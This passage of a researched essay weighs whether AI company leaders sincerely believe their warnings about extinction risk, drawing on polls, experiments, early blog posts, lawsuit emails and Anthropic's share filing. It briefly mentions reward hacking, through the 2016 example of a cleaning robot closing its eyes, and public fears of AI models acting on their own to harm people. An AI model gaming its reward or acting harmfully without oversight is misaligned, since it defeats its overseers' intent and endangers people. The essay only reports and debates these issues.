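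Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group on AI's existential risks, one on its immediate risks and one on its benefits. The fourth read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would react to the subject and not to the writing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely the harms were within ten years and how serious they would be.

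The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines on average ratings. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses.

| Rating | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | +0.12 |
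| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Seriousness of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people slightly more worried about existential harm, though the evidence was weaker when the third experiment measured this on a ten-point scale. They did not consistently make people less worried about immediate harm. The drop of 0.42 is the only result that supports the diversion argument, but it narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction (P = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05) and disappeared in the larger third experiment. Participants thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

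This is good evidence against the simplest form of the argument, that readers frightened of extinction forget about bias. But each participant saw a handful of headlines once, while the public has heard these warnings for years. Participants could also raise one worry without lowering another, whereas a legislative committee with time for one AI bill has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. Records of hearings, grants and enforcement would be better evidence on that than another survey.

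*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which tested messages about AI on 1,063 people, gives the diversion argument some indirect support. Existential risk was the theme least likely to mobilise people in every demographic group. Risks to jobs and children were the most likely to do so. A cynical company would therefore prefer the public to discuss extinction rather than those risks.

Amodei does not fit this description very well, because he has warned loudly about jobs. In 2025 he said AI might push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) found that 48% of people asked about that prospect expressed fear of AI replacing workers or firm opposition to it. Someone trying to distract the public from job losses would be unlikely to make that forecast.

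### What the public thinks of the warnings and the people who make them

Among Americans, concern about keeping AI under human control does not seem to have driven out concern about protecting workers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, taken from 24 to 28 September, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

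Other pollsters got similar results with different questions. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which 55% to 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. In a September poll described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. But they wanted development slowed, not stopped, which is close to what Amodei asked for.

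Many voters held this opinion well before September, so the leaders did not create it then. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, cites a survey from August 2023 in which 72% of voters preferred to slow AI down. Attitudes had also worsened before Amodei's essay. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good had risen from 31% in 2025 to 39%, about its 2023 level.

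People can agree with a warning without trusting the person who gives it. Slingshot Strategies found in the spring of 2026 that Musk's warnings about AI resonated with many people, but a majority did not trust him to manage the risk. Eleven days after Amodei's essay, International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which nearly three in four Americans said technology companies were not doing enough to prevent harm. Only 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*.

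These polls do not directly measure whether people think the executives believe their own warnings, but an older one comes closer to the question of motive. In April 2025, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) asked whether the people and organisations leading AI development represented the respondent's interests. Five per cent said yes, 37% said no and 54% said they didn't know enough to say, so if the leaders issue warnings to become popular, they have had little success.

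### The price of frightening people

Ordinary advertisers do not tell the public that their product might cause a catastrophe, because people who believe it can sue, protest or vote for stricter laws. The subscribers' lawsuit arose from the leaders' own public statements. Nolan reports that on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei himself had described as dangerous.

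A company that wanted to avoid regulation would do better to reassure people. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a national American survey from 2023. People who saw AI as riskier were more likely to support slowing or banning it, while those who trusted AI companies were less likely to. The survey does not prove that changing someone's view of the risk would change the policies they support, but it gives a company little reason to think that alarming voters will prevent regulation.

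AI executives seem to know this. Briefly's *AI CEOs are fear profiting* cites an Axios report that several of them privately feared a movement to ban AI before the 2028 election. Some of these executives may not be the ones issuing warnings. But if the warnings were mainly advertising, it would be odd for AI leaders to go from a one-sentence statement about extinction in 2023 to a request for a slowdown in 2026, when the public was already hostile.

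A company could still have a commercial motive for frightening the public, because its rivals share the damage while it alone may get credit for honesty. Big customers and investors may also want the most powerful model even if most voters dislike it. By September 2026, though, AI leaders hardly needed to convince anyone that their models were powerful. A company worried about its reputation had a better commercial reason to call for restraint, because doing so showed a suspicious public that it was listening.

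## The view that the leaders believe the warnings but act against them

Some critics accept that AI leaders are afraid of what they are building, but complain that this fear affects what the leaders say far more than what they do.

### Karpf on Amodei's priorities

Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes. He does not give Altman or Musk the same credit. But he thinks Amodei's concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", citing as evidence that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". He argues that every step of the September plan would benefit Anthropic, and he expects Amodei to revise any step that hinders the company. He also doubts that evaluators with desks at Anthropic would stay independent of it.

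The share sale is a better test of Amodei's priorities than Anthropic's continued work on AI, because no rival would have become less careful if Anthropic had stayed private for another year. But the sale raised more than $81 billion, according to the Center for AI Safety newsletter *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), and a company that thinks it must stay near the front needs that sort of money for computers. The sale therefore doesn't show whether Amodei wanted to get richer or to keep a careful company in the race.

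Karpf's claim that all the proposals suit Anthropic fits less well with what Amodei proposed later. In November, he suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic already relies heavily on its own models for such work, so this would be an odd rule to propose for its own benefit. But Nolan reports that Anthropic itself will try a wait of only 14 days. That is consistent with Karpf's view, but also with the view that Amodei sincerely wants a rule that binds his rivals too.

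Amodei may want Anthropic to win less for the money than because he distrusts the other people who might win. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a profile in The Information, reports that he long feared Altman and OpenAI would control the most powerful AI. One of Anthropic's investors described him as more like a religious leader than a chief executive. If these accounts are right, his motive may be less greedy than Karpf suggests, but it would also give him an even stronger reason to carry on.

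### One researcher who left and one who stayed

On 8 September 2026, four days before Amodei's essay appeared, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. Coxon worked on pre-training and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026).

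Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still has OpenAI shares, but he criticised OpenAI just as harshly. Giving up the Anthropic shares is a costly signal that he believes what he says about AI. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic's conduct, because he had been there for only four months and said he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat a competitor. He feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that he thought the safety work inadequate to the pressure, though he did not call it fake. He also did not think private companies should make such decisions alone.

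Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" find one. The two men seem to agree about the danger and largely about how unprepared the companies are, yet Hubinger kept his job while Coxon left. Staying doesn't by itself show that someone doesn't believe the warnings.

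### The statement and the protest

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The center had also published the statement on extinction that Amodei signed in 2023. Signatories of the new statement complain that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement "yet races to build it first". They also accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. More than 1,000 people had signed within a week.

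The signatories agree on little else. Constantin (2026) notes in *'Not a safe AI company'* that they include AI safety researchers, advocates of open-source AI and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. Guillaume Verdon, who founded an accelerationist movement under the name Beff Jezos, signed alongside Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had asked for the pause in 2023. People can agree that Anthropic's conduct does not match its words and still disagree about whether AI is dangerous, so the length of the list is not much evidence about the danger. Some signatories also have commercial interests. Thomas Wolf, for example, co-founded Hugging Face, which depends on the open models that critics accuse Anthropic of trying to restrict.

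The following day, protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters made a narrower demand, a ban on recursive self-improvement. Coxon was among the speakers. Police arrested four people for blocking the front doors, according to *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026).

### From "they keep building" to "they don't believe it"

Many people go further than Karpf. Anyone who thought a product might kill everybody would stop making it, they argue, and the leaders have not stopped, so they cannot really think so. This sounds like common sense, but it works only if four other things are true:

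1. Stopping would lower the total risk.
2. The leader could make the company stop.
3. The leader cares more about lowering the risk than about what stopping would sacrifice.
4. People act on their beliefs.

Amodei denies that stopping would lower the total risk, because he expects less careful companies to take Anthropic's place. The other assumptions are doubtful too.

A chief executive has less power than the title suggests. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal authority to dismiss Altman, but more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. A leader who ordered a complete halt might meet similar resistance from staff and investors. But this excuses only a failure to stop completely. Amodei can evidently slow Anthropic down, since he has delayed a model by at least six weeks and, Nolan reports, is moving more than 100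 people from the teams that build its models to work such as alignment and security.

A leader might also believe the warnings but think the possible benefits justify the risk. Amodei went into AI hoping to speed up the search for treatments for major diseases, including some that had affected him and his family. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to help design Claude's character, thinks the risk is not worth taking yet. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) argues that even someone who cared only about people alive today would probably do better to delay superintelligence for at least a few years while researchers learn how to make it safe. If he is right, a leader who goes ahead for the benefits is making a mistake, but may be honest about the danger.

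People don't always act on their beliefs. Many adults know they will die but have not made a will, for example. Even when people do act on their beliefs, an observer can't work out what they believe without knowing what they want. Someone who builds AI may think it is harmless, or may think it is deadly and want to be in charge of it. In the pseudonymous essay *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) infers from Anthropic's conduct that the company plans to race to the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. CA23 considers this plan deeply flawed and expects the lead to be less than a month. But nobody would adopt it without taking the danger seriously.

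Continuing to run an AI company is still slight evidence that a leader does not believe the warnings, because some believers leave, as Coxon did, and people who think AI is safe have no such reason to go. The evidence is only slight because people who feared AI and decided to stay away from it do not run AI companies. The believers who do run them have all found some reason to continue, and the public has to judge whether those reasons are good.

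### Lying, hypocrisy, weakness of will and self-deception

Critics of the AI leaders often use "insincere" and "hypocritical" interchangeably, but different evidence would support each charge. Insincere people say things they do not think, while hypocrites fail to live by what they profess or demand of others. A hypocrite may be entirely sincere, like a doctor who recommends exercise but never does any.

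| Charge | What the leader thinks | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | AI is not very dangerous | Private messages that treat the warnings as marketing |
| Hypocrisy | Everyone should slow down, with an exception for me | Support for a speed limit in public and a request for an exemption in private |
| Weakness of will | My company should slow down now | A planned pause that slips whenever a rival releases a model |
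| Self-deception | AI is dangerous, and so it is best if I build it | A definition of "safe enough" that loosens each time the company reaches it |

The charge of lying fits Amodei's public behaviour poorly. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026), the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a television interview in September in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. Soares complains that Amodei changed the subject to whether Coxon had mainly been criticising Anthropic. The complaint about candour is fair, but a man faking his fear to impress investors would surely have said yes.

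Hypocrisy is harder to judge. R. Jay Wallace, a philosopher at Berkeley, argues in *Hypocrisy, Moral Address, and the Equal Standing of Persons* (2010) that hypocrites wrong other people by holding them to standards they exempt themselves from. By this definition Amodei is not clearly a hypocrite, because the slowdown he asks for would bind Anthropic too. He would become one if the rules he wants were adopted and he then tried to get around them. Wallace signed the MisAnthropic statement, which does not use the word "hypocrisy".

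The signatories' complaint about safety branding fits a different account. In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), the psychologist Jillian Jordan and colleagues found that people dislike hypocrites mainly for giving a false impression, since someone who condemns a fault seems to claim not to have it. Participants did not think badly of people who admitted to the fault they condemned. Amodei has made some such admissions, for instance when he named AI companies as a danger in their own right. But Anthropic also presents itself as the careful company, and a few frank passages in long essays can excuse less as it gains more from that reputation.

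Donald Davidson's *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?* (1970) described a weak-willed person as one who intentionally does one thing while judging that another would be better, all things considered. Amodei says Anthropic should continue, so continuing is weak-willed only if he privately thinks otherwise. The charge of weakness is more plausible on the question of speed. On 12 September, he wrote that frontier companies, including his own, should slow down, but he did not announce the training delay until 30 November. He had taken other steps in recent months, moving dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work. The eleven-week gap may reflect the time needed to change a large company's plans, or he may have waited until the share sale was complete.

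Self-deception is the most plausible of these charges, partly because it requires no bad faith. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people who want to believe something still look for reasons that would persuade an impartial observer, and believe it only if they can find some. In one of her experiments, people read an article warning that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than those who consumed little, but there was no such difference among men.

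This bias could make an AI leader too ready to believe that he is the right person to build AI, even if he doesn't think it is safe. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, accuses Anthropic of this when he warns of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". Coxon told Mills that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help people justify pushing ahead. Carlsmith took precautions against such pressures when he joined Anthropic. He had already published his main views on AI, he planned to keep talking to people who disagreed with him, and he meant to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the company's shares fall. He still thought some risk remained.

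However, a belief can be true even if the person holding it wants it to be. The philosopher Alfred Mele, in *Self-Deception Unmasked* (2001), counts people as self-deceived only if the belief they reach is false. To prove that Amodei is deceiving himself, critics therefore have to show that the world would be safer without Anthropic, not just that he owns shares in it.

### Whether a replacement would be worse

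Amodei maintains that stopping would be more dangerous than continuing. Stanciuc calls the companies' position a trap, because each believes that stopping would give the lead to whoever worries least.

Bernard Williams described a similar predicament in 1973. George, a chemist who badly needs work, can get a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses the job, it will go to someone who will pursue the research more eagerly. Judged only by its consequences, taking the job seems right. Williams thought this reasoning ignored people's special responsibility for what they do themselves, as opposed to what others do if they refuse. Amodei's position is harder to defend than George's even on consequences alone, because George would fill an existing post, whereas Amodei helped to found a laboratory that gives other AI companies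 a reason to hurry.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose Anthropic has a 40% chance of building superintelligence first, and the chance of catastrophe is 5% if it does and 15% if a rival does. The total risk is then 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 15%, or 11%. If Anthropic stopped and its rivals carried on unchanged, the risk would rise to 15%, so Amodei would be right to stay. But with one competitor fewer, the rivals might take more care. If their risk fell from 15% to 10%, the total would also be 10%, and Anthropic would have reduced the risk by leaving. With these figures, it should stay only if its departure would leave the rivals' risk above 11%.

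Nobody knows the real figures. Carlsmith feels worse about the future when he imagines the industry without Anthropic, but he warns that anyone imagining this should also consider what its staff would be doing instead. Many might be doing safety research elsewhere or making OpenAI's models more capable.

In November, Amodei wrote that he thought it possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is consistent with his argument, because if nobody could build AI safely, a careful company would have no advantage over a careless one. But the promise covers only the extreme case in which Anthropic believes safe AI is impossible. It would not apply to the situation Hubinger describes, in which safe superintelligence may be possible but Anthropic has no plan for building it. It also leaves the decision to Anthropic's leaders, who would lose their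 company if they decided to stop.

### An argument anyone can use

The replacement argument can be sound, but careless companies can use it too. OpenAI can say that Google would be worse, and Anthropic can say the same of OpenAI. All of them can say it of Chinese developers, who could say it of them. If each of the five frontier companies thinks it is the most careful, at least four are wrong. Several could truthfully say they are better than whoever would replace them, but the least careful company could not, and its chief executive would probably find the argument just as convincing.

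Carlsmith thinks that the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence now is that someone else may do it anyway. He recognises that people can abuse this justification, for example by saying that others will build it regardless "and I want to be part of the action". A reluctant builder would offer almost the same defence, so an observer has to look at what each does when caution requires sacrifice. If a company is careful only when it gives up little by doing so, it would be no great loss if a rival replaced it.

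Soares does not claim to know whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone's life on the grounds that you can build it more safely than your competitors. But he is confident that people who do so have an even greater duty to do everything they can to change the circumstances that make it necessary. A leader who says the race forces him to build should therefore be among the strongest supporters of a law to end the race, even if his company would lose its lead.

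Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that a company can be the best available and still be "insufficient to meet the moment". Carlsmith takes a similar view of his employer, Anthropic. When he joined, he thought the company was probably good for the world on balance but had a serious chance of playing an important role in human extinction or disempowerment. He thought a time might come when it should drop out of the race even if nobody else did, and he wished he were more confident that it would.

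## What the leaders said before they ran AI companies, in private and under legal duty

A warning from the head of an AI company in 2026 is hard to interpret because many motives could produce it. What the same person said before the company existed, or in an email they never expected anyone to publish, is easier to interpret. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) relies heavily on early statements. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, was not already neutral, having helped write AI 2027, a widely read scenario in which AI may kill everyone. He argues that experts outside the big AI companies are as worried as those inside, that the leaders were giving "the exact same warnings" before they had companies, and that a corporate plot to frighten the public would be "incredibly dumb". He concludes that the explanations based on hype, distraction and regulatory capture are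 all "clearly false".

His claim about early warnings is the easiest to check, because many of the documents are public. These documents support the claim better for some leaders than for others.

### How much an early statement should count

The date of a statement affects how strongly it indicates what a leader believes, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose you think a leader is equally likely to believe or not believe that AI is dangerous, so the odds are 1:1. Under Bayes' rule, you multiply those odds by how many times more likely a believer is to make the statement than a non-believer. A company head who doesn't believe the warnings has several reasons to repeat them in 2026, so suppose a believer is only 1.5 times as likely to give a public warning. The odds become 1.5:1, or a probability of 60%. If you instead find that the leader expressed the same fear years ago, when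 there was little to gain, a believer might be ten times as likely to have said it. The odds would then be 10:1, or 91%.

This result depends on the leader having had little to gain from the early warning. If the warning also impressed a rich backer, someone who didn't believe it would have had some reason to give it, and the ratio might be only three, for a probability of 75%. It would also be a mistake to multiply the ratios for several leaders' warnings as if they were independent, because the leaders moved in the same circles and sometimes read each other's drafts.

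### Amodei in 2013

On 27 October 2013, five people met to argue about the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Eliezer Yudkowsky, its co-founder, expected superintelligent AI to destroy humanity unless somebody first worked out how to give it the right goals. Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford who did not yet work in AI, also attended. MIRI (2014) published a summary that all the participants had approved, along with a 62-page transcript. MIRI had edited and paraphrased the transcript, so quotations from it may not be exact.

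Amodei took the subject seriously but disagreed with Yudkowsky about much of it. Yudkowsky described an AI that learns to make people smile and ends up covering the universe with smiling faces. Amodei thought this implausible, because an AI that understood people well enough to make them smile would have to be strangely designed to have such a crude goal. In the MIRI transcript, he suggested that a large share of "potentially world-ending AIs" might misunderstand the world too badly to threaten anyone. He also thought it should not be too hard to see what was happening inside an AI that only answered questions. Thirteen years later, Anthropic still can't tell from Claude's internals what Claude would do in an unfamiliar situation.

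Amodei did accept some of Yudkowsky's premises, including that an AI could in principle be very capable and still pursue a worthless goal, such as making paperclips. Yudkowsky imagined asking an AI what would happen if they shut it off, and getting the answer that tiny machines would consume the Earth in 19 years. Amodei said they should shut it off anyway. He and Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, were more hopeful than Yudkowsky about getting people to support safety.

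Alexander is right that Amodei was discussing the risk from superintelligence before he had a job in AI. But Amodei spent much of the meeting explaining why Yudkowsky's scenarios might not happen. The transcript makes it hard to believe that he took up the subject to sell Claude, though it doesn't show that he was already as frightened as he says he is today. His alarm grew later, as AI became more capable and he acquired a bigger stake in it.

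### Amodei at Google and OpenAI

Amodei moved into AI in 2014. In 2016, while at Google, he was a lead author on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper about accidents caused by badly designed AI. One of its examples is a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess, and so might close its eyes. Developers still struggle with this problem, known as reward hacking, in 2026. The paper is good evidence that Amodei cared early about misbehaving AI, but it is weak evidence that he feared extinction, because it deliberately leaves out extreme scenarios about superintelligence. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei recalls that the lack of easy answers made him ask more urgently whether to work in the field at all. That may well be true, but he wrote it ten years later, as the head of an AI company.

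By July 2017 Amodei was at OpenAI, which was still a non-profit. According to *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a blogger's notes on a talk with him that month, he thought the most valuable safety research would also help with current problems and could proceed like any other machine learning research. In an interview released later that month by the podcast 80,000 Hours, he said OpenAI's safety team was himself and Paul Christiano, with a third person about to join. He feared that organisations would neglect safety in an arms race to be first, and wanted to persuade them to cooperate. "My hope is that we can," he said, in a passage Alexander quotes.

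This is better evidence than the 2013 meeting because it resembles what he asked for in 2026. He described the coordination problem about four years before he had a company that could benefit from a solution. He still had something to gain, because his small team needed researchers and the episode was about how to become one.

He was apparently making the same case inside OpenAI. Alexander quotes an April 2026 article in The New Yorker, which reports that in 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise on policy and ethics. Hedley gave OpenAI's executives a presentation on avoiding a "catastrophic" arms race, perhaps through a coalition of AI labs that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, could not see how this would help the company beat its competitors and kept asking, "So how do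 we raise more money? How do we win?"

Hedley had no public to impress in that room, and at least one senior colleague found the idea commercially unhelpful. Alexander adds that Amodei later led a safety faction that usually lost, and that Amodei constantly said OpenAI's work was too dangerous to release. But the account of the presentation depends partly on Hedley's memory, and by the time the article appeared, Amodei was running one of OpenAI's main rivals. Even while at OpenAI, Amodei was building the technology that worried him, as he helped lead the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3, the models that preceded ChatGPT.

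### Altman's two blog posts

In early 2015 Altman was running Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts machine intelligence* reproduces this post and its sequel, in which he asked governments to regulate the technology. He suggested, among other things, that a person should have to approve each step when software improved itself. He thanked Amodei, among others, for reading the drafts.

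OpenAI did not exist until that December, so Alexander's argument fits the posts. But Altman was soon thinking about building AI himself. On 25 May 2015 he emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". Less than two weeks later, *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) quoted him as telling a conference that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". He also said that if he were President Obama he might commit $100 billion to AI safety, and that he had recently invested in a company doing safety research.

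The remark about great companies was presumably half a joke, but the fear and the ambition appeared within about three months of each other, and the email presents the fear as a reason for the ambition. In the forum discussion *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a big tech*, one participant argues that Altman's behaviour fits someone who exaggerated the danger to win support for OpenAI and played it down once that became more profitable. Another guesses that he believed what he wrote, since such views were not surprising the year after the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out.

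The second explanation seems more likely, but it makes the posts weaker evidence. *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (The New Yorker, 2015) describes how Bostrom's dense book had become a bestseller by arguing that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Some influential people in technology already found the view Altman expressed interesting, so expressing it probably did him little harm. A ratio of ten would be too high for his posts.

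Altman was more guarded under oath. When he testified to the Senate in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal read out his line about the greatest threat to humanity and suggested that he might have meant the effect on jobs. Altman responded by talking about jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, told the senators that he did not think unemployment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never said what was. Altman then said he most feared that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world". He passed up an obvious chance to repeat his warning about extinction, which suggests that he was not trying to advertise the danger. But he was not fully candid either, since he did not correct Blumenthal until Marcus spoke up.

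### Musk and Hassabis

Musk gave some of the loudest early warnings. In August 2014 he recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". That October he compared developing it to "summoning the demon". He also gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on the risks, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). That was a small part of his fortune but a large sum for the field, where MIRI and Bostrom's institute at Oxford each had a budget of about $1 million a year.

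Musk had no AI company of his own then, though he had invested in DeepMind. His early belief is therefore among the best documented of the four. He still helped start OpenAI and later founded xAI.

Hassabis is a harder case because he co-founded DeepMind in 2010, before the wider public had heard much about the risk. Vanity Fair reported in 2017 that he once told Musk he was working on the most important project in the world, artificial superintelligence. Musk replied that this was one reason to colonise Mars, as a refuge if AI turned on humanity. Hassabis answered that AI would follow people there. This talk of danger evidently did not stop Musk from investing in DeepMind, although he later said he invested mainly to keep an eye on the technology.

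When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Hassabis and his co-founders got Google to promise to set up an ethics board. This is better evidence of their sincerity than a speech, because asking a buyer for limits can make a company harder to sell. But Google did not say who sat on the board, so outsiders could not judge whether the board restrained anyone.

### Emails and testimony from Musk's lawsuit

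In 2024 Musk sued OpenAI and Altman, accusing them of abandoning the non-profit mission he had helped to fund. The dispute made public many emails that the founders had written to one another. If they had regarded the danger of AI as a sales pitch, they might have admitted it in these emails.

In their best-known emails, the leaders seem to have taken the danger of AI seriously. In 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if the company won. In September 2017, during an argument over who would run OpenAI, another co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, told Musk and Altman that OpenAI's goal was partly to avoid a dictatorship by whoever controlled the most powerful AI. Sutskever worried that the structure Musk wanted would let Musk become the dictator. He also asked Altman whether building such AI was truly his main motivation.

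The founders thought about appearances and money too. In November 2015 Musk urged Altman to announce $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. In 2017 Brockman asked in his private journal, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

OpenAI also told the public that it would share its research. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open*, a 2015 essay by Alexander, quotes Musk as saying at the launch that "we want AI to be widespread". Alexander compared this to sending every household instructions for building a nuclear bomb. Within weeks of the launch, Sutskever wrote privately that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup." So the founders valued openness, one of their public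 principles, partly as a recruiting tool. They made no comparable admission about the danger of AI in these exchanges.

Some of the messages were sales pitches. By May 2015 people across the industry knew that Musk was afraid of AI, and Altman was writing to him about an expensive project. In his complaint, Musk accuses Altman of "preying on" his "humanitarian concern" about AI. Musk now competes with OpenAI, and his accusation isn't proof, but Altman did have a reason to sound worried in those emails. The lawyers on both sides also chose which messages to emphasise, and they were arguing about whether a promise had been broken, not whether anyone's fear was sincere.

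Sutskever confirmed under oath in October 2025 that he had sent OpenAI's board a memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" before the board dismissed Altman in 2023. He acknowledged that he had relied heavily on what a colleague, Mira Murati, had told him. His testimony is a reason to want more than Altman's word on any subject, but it does not show whether Altman fears AI.

### What Anthropic told investors

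Anthropic published the documents for its share offering on 26 October 2026. Ortutay (2026) explains in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that a company selling shares to the American public must disclose the main risks to investors. Anthropic used 93 of 335 pages for these risks, while SpaceX had used 38 of more than 250. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) counts 69,800 words in Anthropic's risk section and 15,600 in Meta's.

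Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). It also warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safeguards in place, and that AI systems could take harmful actions at scale without human involvement.

This disclosure is weak evidence of what Amodei believes, even though lying in such a document is illegal. The law punishes companies mainly for leaving risks out. Investors who lose money can sue over an important omission without proving that the company meant to deceive them, while companies rarely get into trouble for listing too many risks. Amodei had also recently published his warning about a swarm of AI agents. Anthropic's lawyers would therefore have wanted a warning in the documents whether or not he believed it,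 so in the terms of the illustration, the ratio here is close to one.

The filing's emphasis is more revealing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety. This is compatible with Mills's description of the risks as some of the most extreme in the history of share offerings, because Mills compares Anthropic with other companies, while Mowshowitz compares the filing with what Anthropic says elsewhere. If Anthropic were using extinction to excite investors, it would probably have emphasized it more in the document written for them. It seems instead to have wanted to look like a normal company.

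Mowshowitz also found that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Six weeks earlier, Amodei had written that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all". A company can need something to win a race and still want rules that slow everyone down, so the two statements do not strictly contradict each other. But someone who read only the September essay would not have guessed that Anthropic's business depended on recursive self-improvement.

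### Researchers without a company to protect

Alexander's other main evidence comes from people who do not run AI companies. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at major AI conferences. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, ran the survey. More than half of the researchers saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly "permanent and severe disempowerment", and 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

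The wording covers both extinction and outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future. In the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was asked. For one version of the question, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among 1,321 respondents. The mean is much higher because some researchers gave very large numbers.

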